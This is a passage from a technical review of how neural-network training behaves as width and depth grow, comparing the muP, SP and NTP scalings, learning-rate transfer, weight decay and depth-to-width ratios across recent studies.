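The boundary is at $\alpha=1/2$ because the output weights start at size $1/\sqrt n$. These weights determine how large a gradient reaches the hidden layers, and each step changes them by about $n^{-\alpha}$. The gradient keeps its usual size as long as this change is no larger than the starting weights, which requires $\alpha$ to be at least 1/2. If $\alpha$ is smaller, the gradient grows with the change. Larger gradients produce larger features, which produce larger changes in the output weights. At $\alpha=1/4$ and width 10,000,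 the first step moves the second hidden layer by about 10 and the third by about 100.

The same reasoning explains why shallow networks showed a larger gap. A network with one hidden layer has no $n\times n$ weight matrix, and each hidden unit sums a fixed number of inputs. It can therefore be trained with a learning rate that doesn't fall with width ($\alpha=0$), as long as the loss is cross-entropy.

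Yang and Hu's theorem doesn't cover the middle regime because it requires bounded outputs. Tensor Programs can't handle diverging quantities, so Haas and colleagues divide the logits by $n^{1-\alpha}$, take the limit of the rescaled logits, and then apply the softmax. Their proof assumes a fixed depth, number of steps and batch size, and a smooth approximation to ReLU. The argument that training fails under cross-entropy when $\alpha < 1/2$ is partly heuristic.

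In the limit at $\alpha=1/2$, the logits become infinitely far apart and the softmax gives one answer a probability of 1, so $\chi$ is zero when the network is right and has full size when it is wrong. Training then resembles the perceptron rule of the 1950s, which changes the weights only after a mistake. This limit also differs from the muP limit in that the first layer's features freeze, because they move by only about $1/n$.

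So the limit depends on the loss function as well as on initialization and learning rate. An SP network with a learning rate proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ has a feature-learning limit under cross-entropy but no limit under squared error.

### Tests on trained networks

Haas and colleagues first measured how far each layer moves, using perceptrons with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10 and a learning rate proportional to $1/\sqrt n$. The second hidden layer moved equally far at every width, the first layer's movement shrank like $1/n$, and the logits grew like $\sqrt n$. These trends were already clear at width 512.

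They then looked for the largest learning rate at which training stayed stable. The perceptrons had eight layers and up to 16,384 units per layer, and the transformers had widths of up to 4,096. The table gives the exponent $\alpha$ with which this learning rate fell as width increased.

| Network | Optimizer | Loss | Predicted exponent | Measured exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | Gradient descent | Cross-entropy | 1/2 | Near 1/2 |
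| Perceptron | Gradient descent | Squared error | 1 | Near 1 |
| Transformer | Gradient descent | Cross-entropy | 1/2 | Near 1/2 |
| Transformer without trainable gains | AdamW | Cross-entropy | 1 | Closer to 1 |
| Transformer with trainable gains | AdamW | Cross-entropy | 1 for hidden layers | Near 1/2 |

The results for plain gradient descent match the theory well. The theory predicts only the largest stable learning rate, but the best rate was often at or near it. On CIFAR-10, the best rate fell more slowly than the largest stable rate as width grew, until it reached that limit within the tested range of widths.

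The last row describes the kind of network that engineers use, and it fits the theory less well. Layer normalization rescales a layer's activations to a standard size and then multiplies each one by a trainable number, called a gain. Each gain acts on a single value instead of a sum over $n$ units, so under Adam it needs a learning rate that doesn't shrink with width. Haas and colleagues suggest that the gains stabilize training and pull the best exponent away from 1, toward the value the gains need. Removing the gains moved the exponent toward 1, which supports this explanation. But the theory doesn't predict a value of 1/2, and each of the AdamW results comes from a single random seed.

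Adam also makes the choice of loss less important. In perceptrons trained with Adam, the exponent of the best learning rate was close to 1 under both losses, because a large error doesn't lead to a proportionally large step. For Adam with cross-entropy, Haas and colleagues place the controlled-divergence regime at $1\le\alpha<\tfrac32$, with the hidden layers learning fully at $\alpha=1$.

If cross-entropy does well in SP because it tolerates growing outputs, its advantage should disappear under muP, where the outputs don't grow. Haas and colleagues checked this by training eight-layer perceptrons with gradient descent on three image datasets and comparing the best training accuracy after one pass through the data. Cross-entropy did much better in SP, while squared error did better under muP, especially in wide networks. This reversal under a change of scaling is the strongest evidence for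 their explanation. It may also mean that part of cross-entropy's popularity is a side effect of the usual initialization.

### Where the explanation may not reach

Steady trends at practical widths can still differ from those in the limit. Haas and colleagues trained perceptrons in SP at a constant learning rate of 0.0001. Theory predicts that the updates to the second hidden layer grow like $n$, but they grew only like $\sqrt n$ because, even at width 16,384, the initial output weights still outweighed the changes from training. When those initial weights were set to zero, the predicted growth appeared at small widths. Haas and colleagues estimate that with ordinary initial weights it would become dominant at a width of about 40 million, where a single weight matrix between two hidden layers would have 1.6 quadrillion entries.

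In language models, a large vocabulary can hide the growth of the logits. Under Adam with a learning rate of $1/n$, where $n$ is the width, the logits grow only through the initial output weights. These can stretch a vector by a factor of about $1+\sqrt{n/d_{\text{out}}}$, where $d_{\text{out}}$ is the number of possible answers. Between widths 256 and 4,096, this factor rises from 6 to 21 with 10 answers, but only from 1.07 to 1.29 with 50,000 tokens. A language model may therefore appear to have a stable limit until its width approaches the size of its vocabulary.

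Cross-entropy also protects only the final outputs. A transformer has other logits in its attention layers, which determine how much each token draws on the others. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) reports that, at high learning rates, training runs risk diverging once the largest attention logit passes about 4,000. These logits also go through a softmax, but here the gradient has to pass back through it, as with squared error on probabilities. Haas and colleagues trained transformers that normalize the quantities used to compute attention logits, so their experiments don't test this danger.

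Growing output logits may cause problems even when training succeeds. They can exceed the range the hardware can represent, and engineers often add a penalty, called the z-loss, to keep them small. Haas and colleagues also expect wider SP networks to become more overconfident, though they didn't test this. They still recommend muP learning rates over a single rate for all layers, because under SP the first layer learns less as the network widens.

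The transformer experiments were small by current standards. The largest model had 1.4 billion parameters and trained on about one token per parameter. The AdamW runs also used weight decay, which may affect how the best learning rate changes with width, as *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) proposes.

Networks can also leave the kernel regime under squared error, at least at finite width. In *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026) study gradient flow with random noise added to the weights throughout training. They prove that a wide enough SP network reaches a low training loss on average, without assuming that its weights stay near their starting values. In their experiments, the gradients of the outputs with respect to the weights moved away from their initial values, so the linear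 approximation no longer held.

This is compatible with the frozen features that Haas and colleagues derive for squared error, because that result holds for ordinary gradient descent and a fixed number of steps as the width grows. Tsipory and colleagues use infinitely small steps, which can't overshoot, and the noise keeps moving the weights for as long as training lasts. Their experiment shows that the network left the lazy regime, but not that it learned more useful features, because noise alone can change the gradients.

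## Do large training runs follow the maximal-update limit?

Large training runs follow the maximal-update (muP) limit only partly. An engineer can tune the learning rate on a small muP network and reuse it on a large one, but this also works under other scalings, so it is weak evidence that large networks resemble the muP limit. In comparisons, muP networks of different widths agree closely early in training but increasingly differ later. Some developers have said they use a form of muP, but for many commercial models there are only hints of its use.

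### Reusing a learning rate on a wider network

For transfer to work, the engineer has to separate what changes with width from what doesn't. For layer $l$ she writes the learning rate as

$$\eta_l=\beta\,\gamma_l\left(\frac{n}{n_0}\right)^{-c_l},$$

where $n_0$ is the width of the small model. Theory supplies the exponent $c_l$. The base learning rate $\beta$ applies to all layers, and $\gamma_l$ is a constant for each kind of layer. If the exponents capture everything that depends on width, the best $\beta$ and $\gamma_l$ are the same for the small model and the large one.

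Lingle (2024), in *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer*, trained SP transformers without the exponents, using Adam with one learning rate for all layers. The table gives some of the validation losses, where lower is better.

| Width | Learning rate 1/1,024 | Learning rate 1/256 | Learning rate 1/64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3.841 | 3.757 | 3.706 |
| 512 | 3.013 | 2.967 | 2.987 |
| 2,048 | 2.738 | 2.902 | 7.247 |

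Each time the width quadrupled, the best learning rate in the sweep fell by a factor of four. Reusing the best rate from width 128 at width 2,048 would give a loss of 7.247 instead of 2.738. When Lingle trained similar transformers under muP, the same base learning rate was best at all three widths.

muP keeps the size of each layer's activations, and of their changes during training, the same at every width, so a given base learning rate should have about the same effect on a wide network as on a narrow one. *The Practitioner's Guide to the Maximal Update Parameterization* (Dey, Anthony and Hestness, 2024) describes a quick test of whether these sizes stay the same, called a coordinate check. It involves training networks of several widths for ten steps and recording the average size of the activations. In the paper's SP transformers, the activations grew with width. Scaling the hidden layers'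 starting weights and learning rates stopped this growth inside the network, but stopping it in the output logits also required muP's output multiplier.

*Tensor Programs V* contains the best-known demonstration of transfer. According to Dey and colleagues, Yang's team tried 200 random combinations of settings on a 40-million-parameter model, then used the best one to train a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. This model performed about as well as OpenAI's 13-billion-parameter GPT-3. The result showed that the method was useful, but Lingle points out that it didn't establish whether the transferred settings were the best ones for the large model. The new model also differed from the original GPT-3 in numerical precision, position encoding and learning-rate schedule.

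Lingle tested three base learning rates, spaced a factor of four apart, on models from 2 million to 10 billion parameters, with widths from 128 to 8,192. The largest model trained on 190 billion tokens. The middle rate was best at every size. At width 128, the highest rate gave a loss 0.048 above the best, but this gap shrank to 0.021, 0.007 and finally 0.002 as the models grew. The best base rate was therefore probably rising, which would mean that muP lowered the actual learning rate slightly too fast.

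Transfer failed in a few of Lingle's smaller experiments, including those with trainable gains in the normalization layers and those with the usual form of weight decay. It also failed with the usual scaling of the attention logits. This is odd because the usual scaling differs from muP's only by a constant factor in these models, which shouldn't matter as width grows. Transfer worked when Lingle used higher numerical precision and averaged over three random seeds.

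### Transfer under the other scalings

Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest comparison in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*. They trained tens of thousands of transformers at 14 widths from 128 to 16,384, with 9.9 million to 26.8 billion parameters. They combined the starting weights and multipliers of SP, NTP, muP and mean-field scaling with three optimizers: gradient descent with momentum, Adam, and a version of Adam that makes each update proportional to the size of the existing weights.

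They gave each scaling its own learning-rate exponent for each kind of layer. Under Adam, for example, SP keeps the rate constant in the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, and makes it proportional to one over width in every other layer. They tuned the constants $\gamma_l$ at width 1,024, searched for the best $\beta$ at each width, and fitted a power of the width to those best values. An exponent of zero would mean perfect transfer. The table shows the results for Adam, with the losses of the 26.8-billion-parameter models.

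| Starting weights and multipliers | Leftover exponent | Change in best base rate, width 128 to 16,384 | Loss, one rate for all layers | Loss, tuned rates per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP | −0.05 | Falls 22% | 2.625 | 2.572 |
| NTP | −0.02 | Falls 9% | 2.592 | 2.591 |
| muP | −0.06 | Falls 25% | 2.727 | 2.599 |
| Mean-field | 0.26 | Rises 3.5-fold | 2.638 | 2.633 |

The base learning rate transferred about as well under SP and NTP as under muP. Everett and colleagues attribute the larger drift under mean-field scaling to rounding, because gradients under that scaling shrink fastest with width and eventually fall below the small constant in Adam's formula. Fixing this improved the transfer.

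SP with per-layer rates also reached a lower loss than muP. The SP model with 15.3 billion parameters even had a lower loss than the muP model with 26.8 billion. *Tensor Programs V* had found that muP did better, but it compared muP with per-layer rates and tuned constants to an SP baseline with one rate for all layers. In the table, that mismatched comparison also favors muP, with a loss of 2.599 against 2.625 for SP.

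Yang and Hu's theorem, under which SP and NTP lead to a kernel limit whenever training is stable, covers plain gradient descent with one learning rate. It is therefore compatible with the good results for these scalings. Even with per-layer rates, Yang and Hu's stability conditions would exclude feature learning, because they assume that changes in the features align with the initial output weights. Everett and colleagues assume that this alignment stays weak, and under that assumption all four scalings have feature-learning limits.

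The measurements of Haas and colleagues contradict this assumption, so the logits of these SP networks should grow with width, though training with cross-entropy can remain stable when they do. Everett and colleagues caution that slow growth may have gone unnoticed at their widths and could cause instability in wider networks. We therefore can't infer from good transfer over a 128-fold range of widths which limit a network approaches, or whether it has one.

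These runs also trained every model for only 50,000 steps, or about 6.6 billion tokens, a quarter of a token per parameter for the largest model. The main runs used no weight decay. In additional experiments that trained larger models for longer, the learning rate seemed to need to fall more steeply with width.

### How weight decay overrides muP

Most developers train language models with AdamW. *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) finds that AdamW's weight decay determines whether the learning rate transfers.

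In standard implementations, each step multiplies the weights by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the weight decay. When muP lowers the learning rate for a wider network, it also weakens the decay. Independent weight decay avoids this because it shrinks the weights at a rate that doesn't depend on the learning rate. Raising $\lambda$ as muP lowers $\eta$, so that $\eta\lambda$ stays constant, has the same effect in a standard implementation. Several groups had already noticed that muP transfers better this way, and Kosson and colleagues confirmed it on language models with up to a billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens.

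To see why it matters, consider how large an update is relative to the weights it changes. Adam moves each weight by about $\eta$ per step. If successive updates are unrelated, each one adds about $\eta^2$ to the mean square of the weights, $\rho^2$, while weight decay removes about $2\eta\lambda\rho^2$. The two balance at

$$\rho^2=\frac{\eta}{2\lambda},\qquad\text{where}\qquad \frac{\eta}{\rho}=\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}.$$

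After enough training, the relative size of an update depends only on the product $\eta\lambda$. The following table shows this for a hidden layer that grows from width 128 to 2,048, with a learning rate of 0.004 and a weight decay of 0.1 at width 128.

| | Width 128 | Width 2,048, usual decay | Width 2,048, independent decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.004 | 0.00025 | 0.00025 |
| Weight decay $\lambda$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
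| Relative update at the start | 0.045 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Relative update after settling | 0.028 | 0.007 | 0.028 |

With the usual weight decay, the wide network's relative updates stay four times smaller than the narrow network's, as muP prescribes. With independent weight decay, they start four times smaller but end up equal to the narrow network's, which contradicts muP but works better.

Kosson and colleagues explain this by measuring weight-activation alignment. The relative change in a layer's output is

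$$\frac{\|\Delta Y\|}{\|Y\|}=\frac{\text{alignment of the update}}{\text{alignment of the weights}}\times\frac{\|\Delta W\|}{\|W\|}.$$

muP assumes that the update's alignment doesn't depend on width, while the alignment of the weights falls like $1/\sqrt n$. Their ratio then grows like $\sqrt n$, so a layer 16 times wider needs relative updates four times smaller. In the language models this held only briefly. The ratio soon fell to about 1 at every width, and from then on, equal relative updates produced equal relative changes in the features. Lingle's upward drift fits this account, because the 10-billion-parameter run used the usual weight decay and would have needed a higher base rate to make up for its small late updates.

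The main reason for the fall is the batch size. When a batch contains $B$ unrelated examples, the update changes the layer's output for each example through that example's own contribution and through interference from the other $B-1$. At width $n$, each interfering term is about $\sqrt n$ times smaller than the example's own contribution, but together they amount to about $\sqrt{B/n}$ times that contribution. The limit behind muP keeps the batch size fixed while the width grows, so the interference vanishes. But the language models used batches of about a million tokens, which at width 2,048 makes the interference about 23 times as large as the example's own contribution.

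Real examples aren't unrelated, especially at the start of training, when almost all of them push the weights in similar directions. Kosson and colleagues approximate the update's alignment by

$$\sqrt{\frac1n+\frac1B+\frac{\varphi}{1+\varphi}},$$

where $\varphi$ measures how far the gradients of different examples agree. With a million tokens per batch and $\varphi=0.1$, the alignment is 0.31 at width 128 and 0.30 at width 2,048, almost independent of width as muP assumes. At $\varphi=0$ it is 0.09 and 0.02. As training proceeds and the agreement fades, muP's assumption therefore stops holding.

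On this account, muP's smaller learning rates help mainly early in training, like a warmup, the common practice of starting with a low learning rate and raising it. Kosson and colleagues tested this by removing muP's learning-rate scaling and adding an extra warmup, stronger for wider networks. When this warmup rose exponentially, the learning rate often transferred well, though training was slightly less stable at high rates. A longer linear warmup didn't work. ResNet image classifiers needed no extra warmup.

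Transfer partly works even without weight decay, as in the main runs of Everett and colleagues, because the weights keep growing in proportion to the learning rate. Eventually the updates and the weights are both proportional to the learning rate, so the size of the updates relative to the weights no longer depends on it.

### Do the alignment measurements conflict?

Haas and colleagues reported that alignment hardly depended on width, even late in training. Kosson and colleagues suggest that their own conclusion may differ because they measured the change in the weights from a single step, whereas Haas and colleagues measured the total change since the start of training.

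The two groups also divided by different norms. Haas and colleagues used the spectral norm, and Kosson and colleagues used the Frobenius norm. As we saw, this choice affects whether alignment seems to fade. For example, if an update at width 2,048 preserves the length of every vector, its spectral norm is 1 and its Frobenius norm is about 45. For any input, the ratio used by Haas and colleagues is 1, the highest possible value, while the ratio used by Kosson and colleagues is about 0.02.

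The measurements are compatible, but the explanations differ. Haas and colleagues attribute the success of learning rates above those muP prescribes to the loss function, while Kosson and colleagues attribute it to what the network needs after the first phase of training. Both could be right, since the loss may determine which rates are stable early in training and the relative updates may determine which of those rates is best. Recording both kinds of alignment in the same runs, with and without weight decay, would help distinguish the two explanations.

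### Optimizers that treat a weight matrix as a whole

Some newer optimizers transform the whole gradient matrix instead of rescaling each weight's gradient separately, as Adam does. Muon, for example, replaces the gradient with a matrix that keeps the same directions but stretches vectors equally along all of them. Shampoo and SOAP are related methods.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, derived muP for matrix-preconditioned optimizers. Under Muon, the learning rate for a square hidden layer doesn't change with width, because the update already has a fixed spectral norm. They tested their rules on transformers with widths from 128 to 4,096. Learning rates transferred across widths better than under SP for every optimizer, but for some versions the best base rate still kept rising with width.

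These versions fix the typical size of an update's entries, so the spectral norm depends on how many directions the update acts on. At width 1,024 with entries of size 1, an update in a single direction has a spectral norm of 1,024, while one spread evenly over all directions has a spectral norm of 32. muP assumes that the number of directions stays fixed as the network widens. With large batches and many steps, that number grows with width, and muP makes the updates too weak. This failure, like the one involving alignment in AdamW, occurs because real networks aren't wide compared with the amount of data they have processed.

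Qiu and colleagues mostly repaired the transfer either by splitting each matrix into fixed-size blocks and treating each block separately, or by rescaling every update to have exactly the right spectral norm.

They also trained models on 20 tokens per parameter, so wider models trained for longer. The best independent weight decay then fell in proportion to 1/width. For AdamW under muP, this is the same as leaving the usual weight decay unchanged, which Kosson and colleagues found to transfer badly. The difference in training length probably explains the disagreement, because halving the decay per step in a run twice as long keeps the total decay the same.

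The choice of scaling can also change which optimizer looks best. With well-scaled settings, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo were all about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW on models with 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With constant learning rates and weight decay, this advantage quickly disappeared as the models grew. When Qiu and colleagues used the one-over-width rule that suits Adam, Muon was less than 1.1 times as efficient as AdamW at 1.4 billion parameters.

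### How close are wide networks to the limit?

Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, trained muP networks of increasing width and checked whether their behaviour stopped changing. They used this indirect test because nobody can train an infinitely wide transformer and compare it with a real one. They used ResNets for images and transformers for text, and mostly avoided repeating training examples.

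Besides matching in loss, sufficiently wide networks gave nearly the same outputs for individual test examples, and their hidden units had similar distributions of values. Their features represented the same pairs of inputs as similar, and the transformers' attention patterns became nearly identical as width increased. On the simplest image task, their losses even had the same short-term ups and downs early in training.

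The width required depended on the task.

| Task | Length of training | Width that came close to the large-width behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m, five million small images | One pass | 128 |
| ImageNet, a large photo collection | Four passes | About 512 |
| Wikitext-103, Wikipedia articles | One pass | About 4,000 |

On the harder tasks, including language modelling on web text from C4, all the networks followed the same loss curve at first. The narrow ones then fell behind, and wider ones did so later. A wider network stays close to the limit for longer, but any fixed width may eventually be too small. Language models with widths of 4,000 or more were already common in 2023, but they train on far more text than the roughly 100 million words in Wikitext-103, so the table doesn't show that they stay close to the limit until the end of training.

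Agreement between successive widths also doesn't prove that a limit exists. The partial sums of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., for example, change less and less but still grow without bound. To test for convergence, Vyas and colleagues fitted the late training loss to $CN^{-\beta}+D$, where $N$ is the width and $D$ would be the loss at infinite width. The fit was excellent on ImageNet and Wikitext-103, which supports convergence. But the exponents $\beta$ differed between the tasks and were far from 1, the value that the standard theory of small corrections to the limit predicts for every task. The small corrections that theorists know how to calculate therefore don't fully explain how real networks differed from the limit late in training.

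Repeating the training data weakened the agreement further. When Vyas and colleagues trained for many passes over 200,000 images, the training loss kept changing with width even in the widest networks, although the test loss settled. In another experiment, they gave half the images wrong labels, and some averages of narrower networks did better than averages of wider ones.

The main comparisons used only muP networks, so the results don't cover SP networks at the learning rates engineers choose for them. Vyas and colleagues also held training time fixed as width grew, and they explicitly make no claim about limits in which both increase together.

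### What developers have disclosed

Everett and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, wrote in 2024 that using one learning rate for all layers was by far the most common choice in practice. That year, Lingle also described muP's adoption as limited, as did Dey and colleagues.

Developers who use SP may still lower the learning rate as width grows. Dey and colleagues plotted the peak learning rates of several families of SP language models, including GPT-3, Gopher and LLaMA, against their widths. The rates fell roughly along muP's trend, because the developers had lowered them through expensive trial and error. Other developers fit a formula to experiments. According to Lingle, DeepSeek used one to set the learning rate and batch size of its 2024 language model from the total computation. Such a rule doesn't correspond to any limit in width alone.

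The clearest statement in favour of muP comes from Dey and Hestness of the chip company Cerebras, who report in their guide that the company has seldom had unstable training runs since adopting it. This is an informal observation from a company that promotes the method. Lingle notes that Cerebras used muP only for models of up to 2.7 billion parameters in its Cerebras-GPT family, which goes up to 13 billion.

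Kosson and colleagues list MiniCPM, LLM360, Falcon-H1 and Cohere's Command A as other models whose published training recipes used variants of muP. Their evidence for the best-known commercial models is only indirect. Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4, the configuration files of xAI's Grok-2 suggest muP, and OpenAI's report on GPT-4 cites *Tensor Programs V*, some of whose authors worked at OpenAI. The citation doesn't show that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with muP, and none of this evidence shows how the companies changed weight decay, batch size or training length between models.

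Even if a developer says it used muP, that isn't enough to show which limit its models approach. Kosson and colleagues use the name for a simpler rule that keeps SP's starting weights and scales only the learning rates. Two developers could also both report using muP but choose different forms of weight decay, and get networks whose features change at different rates for most of training. To work out the limit, if there is one, an outsider would need the starting weights, learning rates, weight decay, batch size and number of steps for models of several sizes.

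## What changes when depth, data and training time grow with width?

Developers rarely increase a model's width alone. The smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-3 family had 12 layers of width 768, and the largest had 96 layers of width 12,288, so depth grew 8-fold while width grew 16-fold. A scaling path describes how width, depth, data, training time and settings change together. Yang and Hu's theorem covers only paths on which depth and the number of training steps stay fixed. If depth grows too, NTP networks can keep learning features, while muP needs extra rules to stay stable. If training time grows as well, there are useful experiments but little theory.

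### The depth-to-width ratio

Roberts and Yaida, whose book draws on research with Boris Hanin, describe an NTP network by the ratio of its depth to its width, $r=L/n$. This ratio is zero in the kernel limit, where width is infinite and depth is fixed, so by this measure the network isn't deep. When $r$ is small but above zero, the units influence one another, features change, and corrections of order $1/n$ describe the trained network well. Above an optimal value $r^*$, the network is too deep for its width and becomes hard to train.

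The depth-to-width ratio halved between the smallest GPT-3 model (12/768, or about 0.016) and the largest (96/12,288, or about 0.008). If OpenAI had only widened the smallest model to 12,288, the ratio would have fallen 16-fold.

Depth increases feature learning because small changes accumulate from layer to layer. In the 2026 talk *Feature Learning in the Proportional Depth-Width Limit*, Li works this out for one training step in a perceptron whose depth $L$ and width $n$ grow in proportion. The learning rate has to fall like $1/L$ because all the layers push the output in the same direction. In Li's equations, the mean square change in the units' values then grows by about $1/n$ per layer, reaching $L/n$ after all $L$ layers. A typical unit therefore moves by about $\sqrt{L/n}$, leaving out constant factors, which is about 0.09 for a perceptron of GPT-3's shape. With only a few layers at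 the same width, it would move by about 0.01. Making the network ten times wider and ten times deeper leaves the figure at 0.09 because $L/n$ stays the same.

The randomness of the starting weights accumulates in the same way. In a linear network, each layer multiplies the average squared activation by the mean of the squares of $n$ draws from the standard normal distribution. This factor averages 1, but typically differs from 1 by about $\sqrt{2/n}$. Over $L$ layers, the signal is multiplied by $L$ such factors. We can use Li's description of this process to calculate how much the signal varies between random seeds, starting from a signal of 1.

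| Width | Depth | Ratio | Standard deviation of the signal | Median signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,288 | 96 | 0.008 | 0.13 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 5 | 148 | 0.007 |

The average signal is 1 in every row, but in the last row this is because a few seeds produce very large signals, while a typical seed loses more than 99 percent of its signal. Gradients vary in a similar way, so a learning rate that suits one seed may be far too large or too small for another. A larger ratio increases both feature learning and variation between seeds, and the best ratio $r^*$ balances the two.

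Growing depth and width in proportion doesn't remove the variation in the tangent kernel between random seeds, because that variation depends only on the ratio of depth to width. The proportional limit is therefore random, and two infinitely large networks with different seeds have different tangent kernels even before training. In the fixed-depth limits, they have the same kernel before training.

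Nonlinearities cause a separate problem in very deep perceptrons. *The Curse of Depth in Kernel Regime* (Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau, 2022) showed that the kernel limit itself becomes trivial as depth grows. To get a useful proportional limit, Li has to weaken the nonlinearity as the network grows. One version multiplies positive and negative inputs by slopes that differ from 1 by about $1/\sqrt n$, such as 1.01 and 0.99 at width $n = 10{,}000$. Thousands of these almost linear layers together still compute a nonlinear function. An ordinary ReLU perceptron won't approach this limit as it grows, and Li has so far derived the limit for only one step of training.

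### A family of scalings between NTP and muP

Yaida (2022), in *Meta-Principled Family of Hyperparameter Scaling Strategies*, showed that NTP ($s=0$) and muP ($s=1$) are the two ends of a continuous family. For any $s$ between 0 and 1, we start from NTP, divide the initial variance of the output weights and the relative learning rate of the output layer by $n^s$, and multiply the overall learning rate by $n^s$.

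Yaida derives the family by requiring that the values in the hidden layers start at order one and that every layer contribute equally to the tangent kernel. The first requirement does not apply to the output, which leaves $s$ free. The initial output would grow with width if $s$ were negative, and the changes in the kernel would grow with width if $s$ were above 1.

For wide and deep networks, the amount by which the tangent kernel changes during training is of order

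$$\gamma=\frac{L}{n^{1-s}}.$$

At fixed depth, $\gamma$ vanishes as the network widens unless $s=1$, which agrees with Yang and Hu's theorem. (The output multiplier of $n^{-3/4}$ from earlier corresponds to $s=1/2$.) For any smaller $s$, we can keep $\gamma$ constant by letting the depth grow like $n^{1-s}$. Suppose we start with 8 layers of width 1,024, a depth-to-width ratio of 0.0078, and widen the network 16-fold.

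| $s$ | Depth needed at width 16,384 | New depth-to-width ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (NTP) | 128 | 0.0078 |
| 1/4 | 64 | 0.0039 |
| 1/2 | 32 | 0.0020 |
| 1 (muP) | 8 | 0.0005 |

The last column matters because the variation between seeds still depends on $L/n$. For $s$ strictly between 0 and 1, that variation vanishes as the network grows, while feature learning continues. Yaida calls this case a "missing limit" in the literature. It is also easier to calculate than the muP limit, because the first few terms of a series describe training well when $\gamma$ is small, whereas under muP the later terms matter as much as the earlier ones.

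The GPT-3 family grew 16-fold in width and 8-fold in depth, which matches the $s=1/4$ path. This match in shape is a coincidence, because there is no evidence that OpenAI set the models' initial weights and learning rates by that path's rule.

After Yaida posted the paper, Greg Yang pointed out that the same family had already appeared in an appendix by Yang and Hu. Yang and Hu had asked which members learn features at fixed depth, while Yaida asked how fast depth must grow for each member to learn features. Both answers are correct. Yaida's calculations cover perceptrons with smooth nonlinearities trained by plain gradient descent. Yaida leaves open which scaling works best and doubts that a single one could suit every problem.

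### Is a scaling that gets worse with width simply the wrong one?

In an online discussion, one participant asked whether feature learning should break down in ordinary networks as they scale up, or whether more data would prevent it. Another answered that developers usually add depth as well as width, so the kernel limit doesn't apply. The GPT-3 family partly supports this answer. Its depth-to-width ratio fell as the models grew, but only by half. The second participant didn't address the question about data.

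A critic raised a sharper objection in an online discussion of the book in October 2022, saying that its results hold for NTP, which is a poor choice of scaling. The critic argued that more parameters should make a system work better, and that if they don't, the natural conclusion is that the parameterization is wrong. Since muP networks keep learning features as they widen, the book's main ratio would then measure only how much a poor parameterization harms the network. The critic added that the book's series works best when the network learns least.

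In a joint reply, Daniel Roberts and Sho Yaida said that NTP is close to what practitioners use, and that NTP networks do learn features at any finite width, or at infinite size if depth grows with width. They also denied that adding parameters should always help. Under either scaling, adding layers at fixed width eventually makes a network harder to train, because its gradients vary more from seed to seed. Many practical networks, including GPT-3, perform well at depth-to-width ratios between about 0.01 and 0.1, where the error from dropping later terms of the series should be roughly the square of the ratio.

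The kernel limit depends on holding depth fixed. Experiments by Vyas and colleagues showed that networks using the neural tangent parameterization (NTP) eventually got worse when only their width increased. But Everett and colleagues later found that NTP did about as well as any other scaling when each layer had its own learning rate under Adam, so part of the problem comes from the learning rates usually used with NTP.

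It is less clear that the series describes GPT-3. Squaring 0.008 gives an estimated error of less than one part in 10,000, but the estimate leaves out constant factors and comes from a theory of perceptrons trained by gradient descent. GPT-3 is a transformer trained with Adam, and each layer adds its output to a running total, which changes how randomness and learning accumulate with depth.

### Adding depth to a residual network

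Almost all very deep networks today work in this way. Each block computes something from the running total and adds the result back to it, which engineers call a residual connection. If we multiply each block's contribution by a power of the depth, the network computes

$$h^{\ell+1}=h^\ell+L^{-\alpha}\,F_\ell(h^\ell),$$

where $F_\ell$ is the $\ell$-th block. The exponent $\alpha$ decides what happens as the network gets deeper, and we can find its sensible range with the same two kinds of sum as for width.

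Before training, the blocks are random and unrelated, so their contributions add up to about $\sqrt L\cdot L^{-\alpha}$. This sum stays bounded only if $\alpha$ is at least 1/2. Training changes all the blocks in related ways, so under Adam the effects of their updates add up to about $L\cdot L^{-\alpha}$ times the learning rate. For the features to change by order one, the learning rate must be proportional to $L^{\alpha-1}$. The table shows the result for 100 blocks, without constant factors.

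| Rule | Multiplier | Total starting contribution | Learning rate | Effect of one block's update | Effect of all updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| muP, no depth rule | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| $\alpha=1/2$ | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| $\alpha=1$ | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |

Layer normalization reduces the problem in the first row, but the best settings still shift as the network gets deeper. Values of $\alpha$ above 1 would make each block's contribution so small that ordinary changes in its weights would have too little effect.

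These multipliers also reduce the variation between seeds. In a linear residual network with $\alpha=1/2$, the standard deviation of the signal is roughly $2/\sqrt n$ times its mean at any depth. At width 12,288 the ratio is about 0.02, compared with 0.13 for the plain linear network with 96 layers. Roberts and Yaida likewise find that residual connections raise the best depth-to-width ratio.

The order in which width and depth go to infinity matters less in residual networks with $\alpha=1/2$ than in the plain linear network. In the linear network, sending width to infinity first gives a signal of exactly 1 at any depth, but sending depth to infinity first makes the typical signal vanish. Hayou and Yang showed in 2023 that in these residual networks, the similarities between inputs before training approach the same values in either order. Hayou's *Commutative Scaling of Width and Depth in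 Deep Neural Networks* extends such results and gives a general framework for deciding when the order makes no difference.

### Depth-muP and CompleteP

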